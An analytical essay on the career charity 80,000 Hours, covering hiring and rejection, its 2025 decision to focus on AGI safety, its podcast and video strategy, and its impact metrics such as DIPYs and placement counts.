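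Some critics think employers should hire freely and then, within 6 to 12 months, dismiss people who don't work out. This would replace guesses about applicants with evidence of how they do the job. Mayer thinks employers who did this would treat people badly. A manager with many doubtful recruits might give each of them three hours of attention a week, perhaps half of it spent looking at their work. That is too little to help them improve or to judge them fairly. Someone who has moved to a new city and tried hard for three months also suffers much more from losing the job than from never getting it.

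He connects this with his argument in *The strategic implications of staff opportunity costs* that giving committed people a good experience may be a significant part of an organisation's impact. Such people may spend decades working on the same problems, so an employer who drives them away loses more than a few months of work. Research on staff turnover gives this some support. A commenter on *How expensive is leaving your org?* who reviewed the research found that the direct costs of hiring a replacement are much smaller than the cost of lost productivity. However, those studies cover departures in general, and an early dismissal may cost less than losing an experienced colleague.

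### What a rejected applicant can infer

An employer that only hires people it thinks have at least an 80% chance of succeeding will reject someone it gives a 70% chance. So a rejected applicant may still be more likely than not to do the job well. A rejection also applies only to one role in one workplace. Someone a remote charity turned down because they need an office and close supervision may do very well in a government department.

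Hiring is also imprecise. *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* describes interviews and work tests as fairly limited, and warns that managers sometimes design a role that hardly anyone could fill. One rejection is therefore weak evidence about an applicant's ability, and ten from similar employers are stronger evidence, although those employers may all be making the same mistake.

Applicants often take rejection much more personally. *After one year of applying for EA jobs* describes feeling that the movement had pleaded for people and then explained that it meant capable ones. Applying also takes a lot of time. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* guessed that candidates might together spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* uses simple models to show how advisers can sincerely recommend gambles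 that mostly fail, and argues that without better data nobody can tell whether the failures are worth it.

Ana's calculation applies to someone who already has an offer. A person deciding whether to apply has to multiply the gain by the chance of getting an offer, and weigh the result against the time and effort of applying. An applicant who is turned down can ask whether the employer hired anyone. If it did, someone else is doing the work. If the post is still empty, the employer probably does hire only people who meet a certain bar, and an applicant who came close has good reason to ask what was missing and apply again.

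## Putting AI first and measuring whether the advice works

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it kept publishing new advice about many others. In March 2025, the charity announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (80,000 Hours, 2025) that it would instead put its active effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

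The staff thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Few people were working on the risks, and governments had not yet settled the laws and norms that would apply, so someone who joined the field soon might have more influence than someone who joined later. The charity called the plan a bet and accepted that it might fail.

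The forecast looks stronger in late 2026 than it did then. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, though they still do some professional work badly.

On its strategy page from May, 80,000 Hours (2026) gives a later date, saying it expects that AI will probably be able to do most economically valuable intellectual work by 2040, and potentially much sooner. The charity explains in a footnote that it chose a conservative date so the page wouldn't become outdated, and asks readers not to treat it as a current forecast. The later date therefore doesn't indicate that staff have become less worried.

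Since the switch, staff have asked how much a proposed article would help make AI go better, rather than how much it is about AI. Work on engineered pandemics can qualify because AI could make them easier to cause. Advice on careers in global health usually can't, and the charity expected to do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. The podcast changed most, as the team planned to raise the share of main episodes focused on AI from about 12 of 38 in 2024 to around 80%. Advisers were already giving priority to people interested in AI. The job board still lists jobs outside AI, but its staff spend less time looking for them and rely more on outside evaluators in areas such as climate change and animal welfare.

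The old articles stayed online. The charity also went ahead with a commercial edition of its general career guide, with two new chapters on AI. It said that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI, and referred people with other priorities to organisations such as Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good.

### Whether the switch should have come in 2023

Mayer blames himself for not making the switch in 2023, when he was interim chief executive. He wrote on the Forum that it was a mistake to stay cause neutral for so long.

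He uses "cause neutral" to mean covering many problems. The term more often means being open to whichever problem looks most important, and 80,000 Hours still calls itself cause-neutral in that sense. On its strategy page, it says it would change its priorities if it no longer thought AI was the most pressing problem.

Some of the reasons for the switch already existed in 2023. The charity ranked AI first, and that year it restarted its headhunting service, partly because staff thought transformative AI might arrive soon. But 80,000 Hours (2025), in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, also reports that the long run of interim leaders made ambitious plans harder. A temporary chief executive who gave up the charity's broad coverage would have made a very large decision for a successor. Mayer may be right that switching earlier would have been worth it, but he is judging his decision with knowledge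 of AI progress that he didn't have at the time. Nobody has published an estimate of what the charity lost by waiting.

### What broad content did for AI

Mayer made this admission in reply to a critic who thought the switch might be bad even for AI safety. The critic argued that 80,000 Hours had been most useful for bringing new people into effective altruism. These people came for career advice or a podcast episode about animal welfare, got into the habit of asking which problems matter most, and in many cases ended up working on AI safety or funding it. According to the critic, they would never have chosen a podcast about AI. The critic also thought a recommendation to work on AI was more convincing from an organisation that had compared every problem than from one that discussed only AI.

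Mayer wrote that he still found both arguments compelling. They were important reasons the charity had kept its broad coverage for so long. He added, in support of the critic, that effective altruists, who try to be morally decent and careful about what they believe, may be particularly good at helping AGI go well.

He replies that the number of people who want to do something about AI is growing relative to the number who want to help others in the abstract. His intuition is that 80,000 Hours will now do more good by reaching people worried about AI, even if it loses some general altruists.

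Some evidence for the trend comes from Wiblin (2026), who reports in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast. He adds that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them, and people who are only mildly worried are unlikely to change careers over it. But 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand people work on the problem, so the field would grow a great deal if even a tiny fraction of the worried public joined.

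An audience's size matters less if its members would have entered the field without help. Suppose 80,000 Hours reaches 100 people who already want to work on AI. Ten get jobs in the field, but seven would have done so anyway, so the charity has added three. It also reaches 100 people who want general career advice. Four get AI jobs, but one would have done so anyway, so the charity has again added three. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could favour either audience. Mayer's trend is enough to decide between the audiences only if people already worried about AI are easier to reach and the charity changes enough of their careers.

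He could make a stronger argument from timing. Someone who starts with an interest in global health may take years to become convinced about AI, retrain and find a job. If AGI arrives by 2030, many of those people will be too late to help. Someone who already wants to work on AI may only need an introduction to an employer. The forecast that motivated the switch to AI therefore also makes the charity's old way of recruiting people less valuable.

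Mayer's reply does much less to answer the critic's point about persuasion. The growing number of people who already care about AI doesn't help convince those who doubt that it should come first. The charity can still show doubters its list of problems and its career guide, which explain how AI compares with other problems. But the comparison becomes less convincing as it ages, and the charity has largely stopped investigating careers in other areas. It says it would change course if another problem became more important, but it is now less likely to notice. When it announced the switch, it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about the likely course of AI. It would also need to keep checking whether the case for other problems had become stronger.

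### Why 80,000 Hours didn't start a second podcast

Some critics wanted the charity to do both. Rocky, a commenter on the announcement, asked it to keep at least a lean version of the old 80,000 Hours and launch the AI work under another name. Rocky argued that small new projects could not quickly match the trust and search-engine rankings 80,000 Hours had built over 13 years. Rocky also argued that if AGI is five years away, people who work on nuclear risks need to do their best work now, whether or not they believe that forecast.

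A staff member answered that the charity had considered a separate AI website and might still build one. But it had to decide what to do with the staff and website it already had, and the site didn't reflect how urgent the staff thought AI was. Leaving it unchanged would have misled readers about what the charity believed.

Mayer's own reasons are more practical. YouTube's algorithm can quickly find a large audience for a new channel, but podcasts grow slowly as listeners recommend them to each other, so existing subscribers are a huge asset. A second feed would also take staff time, which the charity finds extremely difficult to add. In a recruitment notice, Koehler (2026) described staff capacity as one of the charity's biggest bottlenecks, even after it had grown to 50 people. Mayer says the leadership would definitely have left the charity as it was if there had been no trade-off.

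The argument about capacity is convincing, since any episode on vaccines would take time from one on AI. The argument about subscribers is weaker, because it depends on listeners continuing to recommend the show. When Michelle Hutchinson, who had taken over the podcast team, described its plans in 80,000 Hours' *changes to the 80k podcast* in November 2025, several listeners replied that they now recommended it less or not at all. Matt Lerner shared episodes much less with people outside effective altruism, because most of those he knew were sick of hearing about AI. He thought many of them would have listened to three hours on vaccines, subscribed, and learned about AI later. Another listener had recommended the podcast to dozens of people over the years, but to nobody since the switch to AI.

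A few complaints on one forum aren't enough to judge how listeners in general have reacted, and the podcast has become less dependent on recommendations. YouTube accounted for 64% of its listening and viewing time in June 2025, up from 20% in 2024, though 80,000 Hours suspects that viewers there may be less engaged than its other listeners. A member of the podcast team agreed with Lerner that the show had moved too far from what people used to like about it, and planned to look for more unexpected guests and a wider range of topics.

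Hutchinson's evidence that the podcast deserved more investment also came from before the switch. In a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey, 45% of the people whom 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced said the podcast was an important part of that influence. Their answers are good evidence that the podcast worked when it covered many subjects, but they can't show that one mostly about AI will work as well.

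### From plan changes to DIPYs

80,000 Hours has tried several ways of measuring its effect on careers. For some years it used impact-adjusted significant plan changes, a count of people who had changed their career plans because of its advice, with more weight given to the changes it expected to do more good. In 2019 it decided to use two other measures. The first, criteria-based plan changes, counts changes that meet set conditions. The second, discounted, impact-adjusted peak years (DIPYs), estimates how much the changes are worth. Its unit is a year of work at the peak of someone's career, adjusted for how much good the work does, and years further in the future count for less.

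Mayer, writing as brentonmayer, told a questioner on the Forum that the charity had adopted DIPYs and criteria-based plan changes together, not moved from the first to the second as the questioner thought. He referred the questioner to the charity's public list of mistakes for an account of the transition, so the charity evidently saw something wrong with the old approach. One weakness of a single weighted score is that outsiders can't tell whether a rise means more people changed their plans or staff valued each change more generously. A separate count makes that easier to check.

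In 2020, 80,000 Hours estimated how many DIPYs each of its programmes had produced per full-time worker in 2018 and 2019. Mayer later quoted the results but warned that they were "not robust". The table shows them beside more recent figures.

| Programme | DIPYs per full-time worker, 2018–2019 | Results in the 2023 to mid-2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Website | 6.5 | 6.6 million visits in 2024 |
| Podcast | 4.1 | About 375,000 hours of listening and viewing in 2024 |
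| Advising | 3.8 | 1,317 calls in 2024, with an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7 |
| Job board | 2.9 | 142 known placements in 2024 |
| Headhunting | 2.5 | 24 known placements from 491 searches since 2023 |

Converting the recent figures into DIPYs would require knowing who took which jobs and what they would have done otherwise. The older estimates are useful mainly as history. In them, headhunting scored about a third lower than advising, and the charity paused it in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that it was less cost-effective.

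The ranking may well be different now, because it depends on how heavily the charity discounts the future. The website is aimed mostly at younger readers, whose peak years may be decades away, while headhunters fill jobs that are open today. At an illustrative discount rate of 5% a year, a peak year 20 years from now counts for 0.38 of one today, and a peak year two years from now counts for 0.91. Somebody who expects AGI soon might use 20%, which reduces those values to 0.03 and 0.69. The earlier year is then worth about 27 times as much as the later one, up from 2.4 times. This is roughly why headhunting became attractive again. One reason 80,000 Hours gave for restarting it was that programmes with earlier effects had become more appealing.

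### Whether the results support the switch

Mayer says the charity's metrics since the change have been "broadly consistent" with his view that it was the right decision. He didn't say which metrics.

The charity's most impressive public figure measures attention. By September 2025, people had spent more than twice as many hours on its content that year as in all of 2024, when the total was about 579,000. Most of the increase came from video. The first long film on its new channel, about a forecast of very rapid AI progress called AI 2027, had 5.1 million views. This growth is consistent with Mayer's view, but the charity had changed its subject and its medium at about the same time. It had hired a new presenter and started making expensive documentaries, so a similar film about pandemics might also have done well.

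Attention can also be a poor guide to whether people will change careers, as the charity's own advertising shows. Between 2023 and mid-2025 it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The newsletter grew from about 279,000 subscribers at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024, and results generally met or exceeded expectations. Then an internal analysis found that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising people as cheaply as the charity wanted, and the charity cut its annual marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million. One user had similarly warned Mayer that the friends who seemed most convinced by effective altruist arguments were often the least likely to act on them.

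Placements are better evidence. In the first part of 2025, 80,000 Hours counted 15 cases in which headhunting led someone to take a role that would probably have stayed empty otherwise. But it says only that the employer in each case hadn't been considering the person, and that the person hadn't applied by another route. The employer might still have hired somebody else. The 15 cases show that the service found people employers had missed, but not how much more those people achieved than the next candidate would have.

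80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports roughly 181 newly discovered job board placements after a survey of 91 organisations. Employers' median satisfaction was still 8 out of 10, though the number of weaker applicants had grown. The 181 can't be compared directly with the 142 placements known for 2024, because a survey can turn up older placements that the charity had missed. The total also includes fellowships and volunteer positions. Website visits fell over the same period, which the charity attributes mainly to its reduced marketing.

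All this is consistent with the switch having been a good decision, but also with the charity having grown because it hired more people, made better videos and worked in a field with more vacancies. To separate these explanations, the charity would have to measure career changes relative to its spending in the same way before and after 2025. It could then compare people who first came for general advice with people who came for AI, and ask what each group would have done without 80,000 Hours.

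Those comparisons would have to run for several years. People who already wanted to work on AI will tend to change jobs sooner, so early results will favour the new strategy even if the old one would eventually have moved more people. If AGI arrives before the slower group has any effect, the early results are the ones that matter. How we judge the switch therefore still depends partly on the AGI forecast behind it.

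### Whether to publish imperfect figures

80,000 Hours probably has better evidence than it has published. It evaluates its impact centrally, and in 2025 it hired someone to lead this analysis full time. Mayer has mentioned a "scrappy" internal update to the 2020 estimates, which staff hadn't prioritized tidying up and agreeing on.

The public reviews have become much shorter. By Mayer's count, the main text ran to 109 pages in 2019, 42 in 2020 and 14 for 2021 and 2022 together. The charity considered publishing nothing for 2023 to mid-2025 because it wasn't raising money at the time. It then decided to write a minimal review, which it admitted was more positive than it would otherwise have been, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. According to 80,000 Hours' *Organisational reviews*, it now publishes short updates every six months instead.

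Mayer once discussed a related problem with MichaelA, another Forum user, after somebody asked for data on the careers effective altruists were aiming for. Mayer had been excited about a similar project for a month or two, but he didn't think 80,000 Hours was the right organisation to do it because he doubted that the people who applied for its advice were representative of the movement. The charity had discussed adding a question to the annual survey of effective altruists, but the survey team ran out of time or space.

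MichaelA was inclined to think that imperfect data with clear warnings is often better than none, because readers can adjust their beliefs only slightly in response. But many effective altruists trust 80,000 Hours so much that they might take its numbers too seriously despite any warnings. MichaelA suggested that the same data might do good if the survey team or an ordinary Forum user published it, but harm if 80,000 Hours did.

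That is a good reason for caution with figures meant to guide career choices, but a weaker reason to withhold estimates of the charity's own results, which mostly interest donors, critics and people deciding how far to trust its advice. The 2018–2019 estimates were rough, and Mayer still quoted them with a two-word warning. Equally rough estimates from before and after the 2025 switch would let outsiders check his claim that the metrics support the switch.
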